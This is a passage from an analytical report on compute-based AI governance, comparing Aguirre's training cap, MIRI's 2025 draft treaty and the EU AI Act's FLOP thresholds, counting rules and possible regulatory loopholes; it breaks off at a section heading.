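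At a more realistic 40% utilisation, the 116 days become about nine and a half months and the three years become almost eight. Few developers would spend eight years on one run, because better chips and methods would make the model obsolete before it was finished. In six months, already a long training run, a 10^19 FLOP/s cluster at that utilisation performs about 6 × 10^25 operations. If the 10^19 limit applies to facilities, it is therefore much stricter than the 10^27 cap, which would rarely constrain a developer using one site. Llama 3.1 405B stayed far below the total cap, but Meta trained it on up to 16,000 H100s, a cluster that would have been illegal under the speed limit.

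A speed limit of this kind would mainly give inspectors time to notice a violation. If a government or company broke the agreement using a facility within the limit, the run would take years to reach 10^27. The delay shrinks if the violator can join several facilities. Ten sites at the limit, linked well enough to train one model at the same utilisation, would get there in nine and a half months. A facility limit therefore also needs a rule on connections. Aguirre describes chips that communicate only with an approved list of other chips, so the hardware itself would cap the size of a cluster. He believes existing chips already have the features needed for a first version. He is more optimistic about this than Al Ramiah and colleagues were about chips that count their own operations.

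Together, Aguirre's two caps could also limit how long an autonomous system may work without human involvement. One passage of his plan applies the 10^27 limit to all the computation behind any output, including both training and running the model. If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and left it running by itself at the maximum permitted speed, with each output feeding into the next, it would use up the other 5 × 10^26 in 58 days. Any further output would then be illegal unless a person significantly changed the model's input. However, Aguirre's appendices apply the 10^27 cap only to training, so it is unclear whether he intended this.

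### Counting a teacher model's compute

A cap on total operations has to specify which operations count, and Aguirre's definition is unusually inclusive. He starts from the "compute causal graph" of an output, meaning every digital computation whose result could have changed that output. The graph covers training, fine-tuning and data preparation. If another AI model supplied some of the data, the graph also includes the computation behind that model and behind any model that supplied data to it. The count stops where a person has significantly changed the input. In doubtful cases, a computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no influence.

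For a single model trained on human writing, Aguirre's count equals the usual figure. For a fine-tuned model, he adds up the computation used for the original model's training, the fine-tuning and the preparation of the fine-tuning data. For a distilled model, he also counts the training of the "teacher", the larger model whose outputs it learned from. Aguirre notes that guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, count less computation.

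As an example, take a student with 30 billion parameters that learns from 5.6 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D formula, its training takes 10^24 operations. A teacher with 500 billion active parameters, itself trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, wrote all of the text. Writing costs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the teacher spent

2 × (500 × 10^9) × (5.6 × 10^12) = 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP

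on the student's data, more than five times the cost of training the student.

| What the count includes | Student's total |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Also the writing of its training data | 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Also the teacher's training, as Aguirre proposes | 5.07 × 10^26 FLOP |

On the first two counts, the student falls below 10^25 and its developer has nothing to report. On Aguirre's count, it has used half of the permitted total. The developer must report it and cannot avoid strict liability on grounds of size, because that exemption requires a total of 10^26 or less. Under Erben and colleagues' rules, the total would be 6.6 × 10^24 if the teacher generated the data specifically for this student, and 10^24 otherwise. The EU AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

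The argument for counting the teacher's operations is that the student's abilities largely come from the teacher. The rule also closes a gap in limits on single runs. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations, has it write the training data for a second model of the same size, and then uses the second to teach a third. Each run is well below the cap, yet each model may be better than the last. Aguirre's method gives the second model a total of at least 8 × 10^26 and the third at least 1.2 × 10^27, so the third is banned. The cap therefore applies to a whole line of models, which suits a plan meant mainly to stop AI systems from improving their successors without end.

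The rule has awkward results for small developers, though. A student model that learned from two unrelated teachers of 6 × 10^26 operations each would exceed the cap, even though both teachers were legal and the student's own training cost only a million dollars or so. A teacher trained with exactly 10^27 operations could have no legal students, even small, specialised ones. Aguirre wants the industry to move towards such models, and notes that developers already make them by distilling larger ones. Being narrow could still exempt a student from strict liability, but not from the cap.

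A bigger problem is that developers often lack the information they need to apply the rule. Much of the text on the public web now comes from large models, and most of it is unlabeled. Changing any of that text could in principle change a model trained on it, so a strict reading of the rule requires the developer to add the full training compute of every model whose writing ended up in the data. One article by GPT-4 would add 2 × 10^25 operations, enough to bring a university project above the reporting threshold. The article would add nothing if a person had substantially rewritten it, but the developer has no way to find out. Most companies also don't publish the training compute of their models, so even a developer who knew which model had written a text might not know how much to add.

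Aguirre proposes that every output eventually carry a cryptographically signed record of the computation behind it. A developer who bought a million answers directly from an AI company could then add up the recorded computation. But the record would be lost when someone copied the text into a web page, and the uncertainty comes from such copied text.

One possible fix is to count a teacher only if it produced at least, say, a tenth of the training data. This would exempt stray web text, but also cases where a small amount of machine-written data makes a large difference, as it did to the mathematics score in Erben and colleagues' example. It seems more workable to count a teacher when the developer deliberately collected its outputs or bought a data set that someone else had collected from it. An inspector could check this against purchase records and usage logs.

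The human cut-off would also need to be changed. If a company trains twenty trial models and a person picks the best, Aguirre leaves the other nineteen out of the total. If a program picks the best by test score, the discarded trials affected the result and seem to count. Two companies could therefore do identical work and report totals that differ twentyfold, and the company that used a program could lower its total by having an employee confirm the program's choice.

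### From a national halt to an international agreement

Aguirre expects the United States to move first. In his example, the executive branch cites national security and asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request goes to companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. (Read literally, the last group would be small, since Aguirre says one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the vast majority of the relevant chips. He may have meant chips designed in the United States.) The government also opens talks with other countries that host AI development and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse to take similar steps.

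American rules would follow within about a year. Companies would register training runs above 10^25 FLOP, chip makers would build in the permission system for clusters of 10^18 FLOP/s, and chip holders would report how much computation they had done. The United States, China and any other country that can make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each member would impose requirements on its own chip makers at least as strict as the American ones. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on advanced hardware, and members could get technical help. Finally, the chips would report directly to the agency, and limits agreed between the agency and its members would become law in every member country.

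So for most of this process the 10^27 cap would be an American measure that the US government could withdraw. Aguirre thinks that at least China and the United States must each decide, for their own reasons, that they do not want superintelligence. He admits that attempts to stop major powers from developing a technology they strongly wanted have a poor record. ControlAI also begins with domestic law and hopes to persuade countries such as Britain, France and China to accept American standards. Its regulator would have commissioners from both parties, like the Securities and Exchange Commission, and this design would be hard to reproduce in a one-party state. Aguirre calls *A Narrow Path* the more centralised plan, because it would direct all frontier development through a single international body. He endorses it, but expects it to need even more political will than his own plan.

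Once the agency existed, it could raise the cap if developers found a way to prove their systems safe, or lower it as algorithms improved. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, the agency would have to cut the cap tenfold every two and a half years to keep banning the same abilities. After five years the cap would be 10^25, the level at which the duty to report now begins. Aguirre accepts that if the most capable models followed the same trend, a limit on computation would not stay useful for long.

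## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement of 2025

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Like the treaty Miotti proposed in 2023, it bans training above 10^24 FLOP, but it lets people keep the models they already have and also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and think a real agreement might leave such details to separate documents.

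The draft is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its training limits is aimed at superintelligence.

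Article XII lets members act against a state or company that is trying to build superintelligence, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on its hardware. An unauthorised run just above 10^24 FLOP, which costs about a million dollars, would fall under this presumption and so could prompt such action. Any action would have to be necessary and proportionate.

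Scher and colleagues build the agreement around the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Other countries would have a reason to join, because members could run existing models on AI chips under supervision but would normally refuse to sell chips to outsiders. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, test models and propose technical rules.

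An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. That draft has the same training thresholds but gives much more power to a central agency. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 keeps these thresholds, as does the shorter text that Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings that July.

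### Declaration, approval and the ban

| Training run | Rule in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No declaration or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Declaration, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

Under the draft agreement, a government must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP in its territory to the Technical Body before the run starts. The report includes all the code and data, and an estimate of the total operations. Staff of the Technical Body can examine the data under supervision, and may reject the run if the developer doesn't show them enough. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes.

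The inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist kept by the Technical Body. During training, the Technical Body can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

By the 6 × N × D formula, 10^22 operations are enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 240 billion tokens. That costs about $12,500 on H100s that run at 40% of their top speed and are priced at $1.80 an hour. A university group could therefore need written permission from two governments' inspectors for a fairly cheap experiment. The earlier draft is less strict with developers, because training counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period. That draft also has no whitelist.

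The two versions also treat confidential information differently. In the earlier one, the agency keeps information about a declared run to itself unless it finds a violation. In the later one, the Technical Body passes everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments, so that each can check compliance for itself. An American company would have to let Chinese inspectors see how it trains its models, and a Chinese company would have to let American inspectors do the same. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away, but Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information.

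The Technical Body can make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology. An exception can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between the two thresholds. Either the American or the Chinese government can veto an exception. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, an exception needs a two-thirds vote of a larger council.

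Article II also fixes the flaw in Miotti's definition of FLOP, which covered only 32-bit operations. The new rule counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one and a 32-bit operation presumably as two, though the draft doesn't define "equivalent". Either way, a developer can't lower the total by switching formats.

Unlike Aguirre's rule, the draft's rule leaves out the computation used to train a teacher model. A developer could distil a strong existing model into a new one and count only the new model's training. The whitelist could prevent this above 10^22 FLOP, because the draft lists data generation among the methods used to create frontier models. Below 10^22 FLOP, only the limits on research would apply.

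### Existing models and the limit on post-training

Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of them, and no government could recall every copy. The draft therefore lets people keep using these models but limits further training. It classes any additional training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP.

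For DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, 10^23 operations would cover about 450 billion tokens of further training, equal to 3% of the amount in its original training data. For Llama 3.1 405B, they would cover about 41 billion tokens. Either amount is enough to teach a model about recent events or adapt it to a profession, though the inspectors would have to approve the training.

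The limit on post-training leaves much less room for the kind that produces reasoning models. Erben and colleagues estimate that turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about seven times the limit. Without a separate rule for post-training, a developer could have used up to 10^24 operations to post-train each of the strongest existing models, and the freeze would have had little effect.

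The rule applies to each run, and the draft doesn't say whether successive runs on one model add up. If they don't, eleven runs just below 10^22 FLOP could together exceed 10^23 FLOP without any of them needing approval. A running total for each model would close this gap, at least in facilities that inspectors can monitor. The text also applies the limit to new models, although the commentary says it is meant for old ones. Read literally, it allows a new model 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and another 10^23 FLOP afterwards.

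### Sixteen H100s and the time they need

To make the thresholds enforceable, Article V requires governments to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. Governments have 120 days to do this and must update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

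Scher and colleagues chose this limit so that a cluster outside the register could reach the lower threshold but would take impractically long to reach the upper one. They calculate 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. These figures assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic". An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so half its 8-bit speed equals its full 16-bit speed:

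16 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

Dividing 10^22 by that speed gives 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, so the arithmetic is right. But a cluster doing 16-bit training would need 100% utilisation to finish that quickly. At a more typical 40%, every duration would be two and a half times as long.

| Total for 16 H100s | 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 16-bit, 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 18 days |
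| 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 5 years |

It makes sense for inspectors to plan for the faster figures, since someone breaking the rules would use the fastest format that worked. The time could fall further with 4-bit training. The draft rates chips by speed multiplied by the number of bits, but its training threshold counts all operations equally, whatever their bit length. A cluster of newer chips with the same rating could do twice as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones. If 4-bit training worked well enough, such a cluster would reach 10^24 operations in about a year.

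The middle row shows a bigger weakness. An unregistered cluster would need years to train a forbidden new model, but only about ten weeks to reach the limit on post-training an existing one. The existing models are also the more capable starting point.

The later version adds a limit on memory, which makes it harder to retrain large models on unregistered clusters. Under this limit, a cluster must also be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, as much as 16 H100s. Conventional training takes around 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips have to store each parameter along with the error signal and running averages used to adjust it. An unregistered cluster could therefore fully retrain a model of up to about 80 billion parameters. Fully retraining DeepSeek-V3 would take more than eight times the permitted memory. Lighter methods, which leave the original parameters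 unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, would still fit. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit mainly to stop people from splitting a training run across many small clusters.

A large registered facility can train a model between periodic inspections. According to Scher and colleagues' table, 100,000 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in under three hours, so an inspector who visited once a month would find only a finished model. Article VII therefore requires continuous monitoring and lets the Technical Body restrict the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a model does. If the Technical Body can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

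### Who may change the numbers

The Technical Body may revise the training thresholds and the cluster limit, but any member of the Executive Council can veto a revision. If waiting would create a security risk, the Technical Body's Director-General can change a threshold or the limit immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it by consensus.

Either the United States or China could therefore stop the other from raising or lowering a threshold. Scher and colleagues regard the veto on increases as protection against short-term pressure to loosen the rules. But if tests showed that models trained with 5 × 10^23 operations had become dangerous, and one of the two governments disputed the results, the old threshold would return after a month.

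In the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the council's fifteen members are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones. Changes need a majority of those present and voting, and ten members make a quorum. At the smallest valid meeting, six votes could therefore change the threshold for the whole world, even if both the United States and China objected. This rule would make it easier to keep the threshold up to date, but it is hard to imagine either country agreeing to it.

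In both versions, the revisions are based on tests of newly trained models. The Technical Body can evaluate any model from a declared run, including runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, to see what a given amount of computation can achieve. If models in this range improved from year to year, the Technical Body would learn that methods were advancing despite the agreement.

### Choosing a number under uncertainty

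MIRI explains its choice of numbers in a separate essay, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The goal is to allow the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing catastrophic risk. Setting a threshold too low would mean losing much of the value of AI, and setting it too high could be disastrous. But nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence or an AI that can do AI research on its own.

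Scaling laws can't determine where to set the compute threshold, because they predict a model's loss, which has no direct meaning outside the training process. A regulator would need to know what loss corresponds to a capability such as designing a weapon. Researchers have tried to link the two by estimating when a model's output becomes indistinguishable from a person's, or by relating loss to scores on standard tests. The tests would have to reflect what the model can do in real use, which is notoriously hard to ensure. Scaling law predictions also depend on methods and data staying the same. Forecasts might become reliable if a halt had lasted for some years and methods had stopped improving, but MIRI sees no way to make reliable forecasts now.

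The essay compares AI developers to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but has almost no idea how far away it is, and argues that they should brake hard. MIRI adds that a danger may already be close, since AI companies have said they can't rule out that their models would substantially help a novice make biological or chemical weapons.

The draft would do more than stop training runs from growing. It would ban those above 10^24 FLOP, and the largest runs of 2025 used about 500 times that much, or 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The limit is this low mainly because training methods keep improving. MIRI assumed that the agreement would take effect one or two years after publication and that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. By then, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had taken 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 at the time of writing. The lower figure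 is close to DeepSeek-V3's training compute, and the higher one exceeds that of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI that took about 5 × 10^24.

The rest of the factor of 500 is a safety margin in case methods improve despite the agreement. Threefold progress each year would use up the whole factor about five years and eight months after publication. A run of 10^24 FLOP could then produce a model as capable as the best of 2025. At the rates of 16 to 60 times a year that MIRI estimated a month later in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), this would take about two years or less.

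MIRI's essay says that with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the world would be taking "a gamble" that nobody can build superintelligence with that much computation and the methods that exist when the agreement begins. Below 10^22 FLOP, where no inspector looks at the code, the world would also be gambling that even illegally improved methods would not be enough.

The lower threshold, 10^22 operations, has a more practical basis. A hobbyist is very unlikely to cross it by accident, because a home computer with a third to a tenth of an H100's capacity would take roughly two and a half to eight years to do so at 40% utilisation. Models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. MIRI acknowledges that higher thresholds would be easier to monitor, but gives this little weight. It also concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s.

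### Why the draft also restricts research

As with Aguirre's cap, the threshold would have to fall as methods improved to keep banning the same capabilities. At a threefold annual rate:

threshold after t years = 10^24 / 3^t

After a little more than four years, the training limit would fall to 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft now starts requiring approval. The cluster limit would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. A year or two after that, it would cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

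Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Inspectors can't prepare for a discovery like that the way they can for a steady trend. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computation that the thresholds would never apply to it.

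Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training AI outside monitored facilities, on better AI chips and on better ways of making them. More efficient chips would make a secret data centre easier to hide because it would draw less power. The Technical Body sorts restricted research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, is not restricted.

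The two kinds of limit depend on each other. With research limits alone, developers could still build stronger models by using more chips. Checking the code of declared runs against the whitelist also helps enforce the research limits, because an unfamiliar technique is evidence that someone has been doing forbidden research.

The current wording may be too loose for this purpose, though. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft restricts any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more capable or more efficient, and all research into approaches other than machine learning. The current version covers only changes with a "significant" or "dramatic" effect. A new technique that saves 10% of the computation is hardly dramatic, but twelve of them together make training more than three times as efficient. If the threefold annual improvement comes mostly from small steps like these, much of it could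 continue legally. Inspectors could still refuse to whitelist new techniques, but that would not prevent their use in runs below 10^22.

### The objection that the ban is too low, or too high

Like Miotti's cap, the ban would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-V3. One reader suggested basing the limits on the largest existing runs instead, since those have caused no catastrophe. An unregistered cluster should need about 50 years to match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, even after a tenfold improvement in methods. On that basis, the cluster limit could rise from 16 H100s to about 64.

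Whether the higher limit makes sense depends on what the agreement is trying to prevent. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a cluster of 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, so the limit is reasonable only if training runs of that size are safe. A tenfold improvement is also a small allowance for 50 years, since at a threefold annual rate it would take just over two. The proposal works only if the research restrictions hold very well, and it gives no reason to expect that.

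Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, governments would need to control how people use it as well as what they train, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement is less secure now that AI does a growing share of AI research. The draft has few provisions for dangerous uses of existing models.

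Earlier arms treaties also set limits below existing levels. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up thousands of warheads. The MIRI draft requires less in one respect, since nobody has to delete a model. However, the naval powers knew what a battleship could do, whereas governments that joined the MIRI agreement would be giving up future models because of a danger they can't measure.

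Other critics think 10^24 could be far too high. If someone could build superintelligence with 10^20 operations, a single H100 could do it in little more than a day, and no inspector could prevent that. These critics argue that a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit. The draft's best defence is that an imperfect limit can still gain time. With the methods of 2025, developers needed vast amounts of computation to build the strongest models, and the research restrictions would help prevent the development of methods that need less.

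### The objection to limits on research

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that it is unavoidable here. Their enforcement plan includes interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. The earlier draft also called for monitoring the researchers' whereabouts. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. They admit in the commentary that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without attracting attention.

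Scher and colleagues point to the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens discovered it. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. A rule against publishing machine-learning research would affect many more people and a technology already in everyday use.

Critics also worry that governments could abuse their powers to centralise chips and track researchers. The institute replies that an aligned superintelligence could give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, which on the present course might be between one and ten people. Even readers who accept this argument might want stronger protections, since the draft leaves safeguards against domestic abuse to each government.

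Some people who also fear superintelligence object for a different reason. They want developers to keep training stronger models, under supervision, up to the limit of what people can reliably control, and to use those models to help with safety research. They agree that more years of work would be useful, but argue that safety researchers would also benefit from better research assistants and more capable models to study, which a ban at 10^24 FLOP would deny them.

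Scher and colleagues doubt that the plan would work, because the first systems able to solve the hard safety problems might already be too dangerous to trust, and weaker ones might not help much. The draft also leaves some room for the critics' approach, because safety researchers could request an exception to train a larger model. Defenders of the draft expect governments to grant such requests when independent experts agree that the computation is necessary. But any one government could veto a request, and it would have good reason to do so if it suspected that the project had military value. The main disagreement is over whether people can control models strong enough to speed up safety research.

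### The objection that there is no exit

Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for ending the halt, including a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. The articles include none of these conditions, and Scher and colleagues set no test for when governments have met them.

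Advocates of a supervised build-up consider this a serious flaw. Over thirty years, governments change and countries may leave. Some of these critics have run war games in which such regimes often broke down. If the halt collapsed after ten years, the world might have better chips but little more knowledge of how to make advanced AI safe.

Defenders answer that the Executive Council can raise the thresholds once developers produce convincing evidence of safety, and that the people in charge then will know more than anyone writing conditions today. That is a fair reason not to fix a technical standard in advance. But two rival powers must both agree to the decision, and this answer doesn't explain how they would do so when one may expect to gain more than the other from resuming. One possible compromise is to set the length of the halt and create a separate organisation at the start to write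 the conditions for what follows.

A country can also leave by itself, with twelve months' notice. It must then let the other members remove or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it can still be sanctioned or attacked if it tries to build superintelligence. A small country might submit to this, but the United States or China could refuse, and the institute cites North Korea as a warning. The institute mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's chips, but leaves them out of the draft.

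## The European Union's AI Act

No government has signed any of the drafts described so far, but the European Union already applies the same compute threshold in all 27 member states. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Foreign developers, such as American or Chinese companies, also have to comply if they offer a model in the Union, wherever they trained it.

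The Act uses its threshold to identify models for closer supervision and doesn't ban any training run. The threshold applies only to models that a company puts on the European market, so a model that a developer keeps for its own research is exempt at any size. AI systems used only for military or national security purposes are also exempt, whereas both Miotti's draft and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would cover military models.

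### The presumption at 10^25

Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Regulators would find that hard to judge model by model, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP in total to train it. That threshold was still in force on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*.

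Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. (A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.) If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack. These extra duties begin with the main pre-training run and last as long as the model is in use. Providers of free, open-source models can normally skip much of the documentation, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

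The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how this works in practice. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

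The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run starts, so the Commission can learn of a large model months before it exists. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains the method. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring the total, even after release, because any further training by the same company counts toward the same model's total. Successive post-training runs therefore add up under the EU rules, while MIRI's draft leaves open whether they do.

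The provider can argue in its notification that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. It would usually argue that the model is not among the most advanced, citing benchmark results or, if training isn't finished, forecasts of them. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe. Safeguards can help the provider meet its duties, but they don't exempt it from them.

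Unlike the Conditional Treaty, the rules are clear about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. All the duties continue to apply until the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted the arguments. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts later change substantially.

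### Designating smaller models

The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, lists the criteria for this decision. They include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data set, the training compute, benchmark results and the model's reach, such as whether at least 10,000 registered businesses in the Union can use it.

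This power matters most for distilled models, which can be much more capable than one would expect from their own training compute. The Commission has to show that a model below the threshold has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, whereas the provider of a model above the threshold has to show that its model is not among them.

A provider whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment from six months after the designation if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notification. The duties then apply retroactively from when the model met the legal test, and the provider may have to pay a fine.

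### What counts towards the total

The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under the guidelines' general rule, providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and other tests that don't improve the model |
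| Generating synthetic (machine-written) data that is not public, including samples later thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any earlier model whose parameters the developer reuses or merges into the new one | Training a teacher model used for distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during post-training |
| | Experiments that only teach the developers something |
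| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The rule on synthetic data can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. In the example for Aguirre's plan, the student model's own training took 10^24 operations and generating the teacher's text took 5.6 × 10^24, so the student's total under the EU rules is 6.6 × 10^24, below the threshold. If the teacher had generated ten times as much text and the developer had kept only the best tenth, the discarded text would also count. The total would then be 5.7 × 10^25, above the threshold, even though the student's own training would be the same.

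If the developer published the data set, the total would apparently fall back to 10^24. The European Commission does not count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. This exclusion means developers don't have to account for stray machine-written web pages, which make Aguirre's rule so hard to apply. Read literally, however, the exclusion also covers a developer who generates data, uses it and then posts it online. The Commission could object that this developer knows where the data came from, but the guidelines don't distinguish between the two cases.

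The exclusion of the compute used to train the teacher model, which Aguirre would count, is more significant. A company can distil a very large model into a student that stays below 10^25 FLOP, provided that it doesn't generate too much data for the student. The main remedy is for the Commission to designate the student as a model with systemic risk.

### Estimates and the 30% margin

Providers may use either the hardware method or the operation count. All operations count equally, regardless of precision. For the operation count, the guidelines offer the formula 6 × N × D, with N as the total number of parameters, but only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Using the total number of parameters would overstate the operation count for a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3.

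The guidelines require only one of the two estimates, although Erben and colleagues had recommended both. The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure, and the provider must document its assumptions.

An estimate of 9 × 10^24 could thus stand for a true total of anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. For a model that really took 1.2 × 10^25 operations, any estimate between about 9.2 × 10^24 and 1.7 × 10^25 would be within the margin, so one honest provider might notify the Commission of such a model while another did not. The margin matters only for models close to the threshold and makes no difference for one at 4 × 10^25. A provider whose estimate falls just below 10^25 doesn't have to send it to anyone, so the Commission would see the calculation only if it asked.

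### The lower threshold of 10^23

The Act's basic duties apply to every general-purpose model, which it defines as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. This definition has no numerical threshold, so the European Commission added one. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

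The 10^23 figure comes from an explanatory passage in the Act, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The Commission looked at eight widely used models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and estimated that their training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. By the 6 × N × D formula, a model with exactly one billion parameters reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens, more than DeepSeek used for a model hundreds of times larger. Developers now train small models on enough text to make 10^23 operations realistic.

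The Commission's consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22, according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that the Act should not cover models like the smallest ones in its original sample, which universities and nonprofits had trained purely for research.

The criterion is only indicative, so a model can meet it without being general-purpose. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because its range of tasks is too narrow. A weather model trained with the same amount of compute doesn't meet the criterion, because it doesn't generate language, images or video. In July 2025, The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had found at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that may have been.

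### When a modifier becomes a provider

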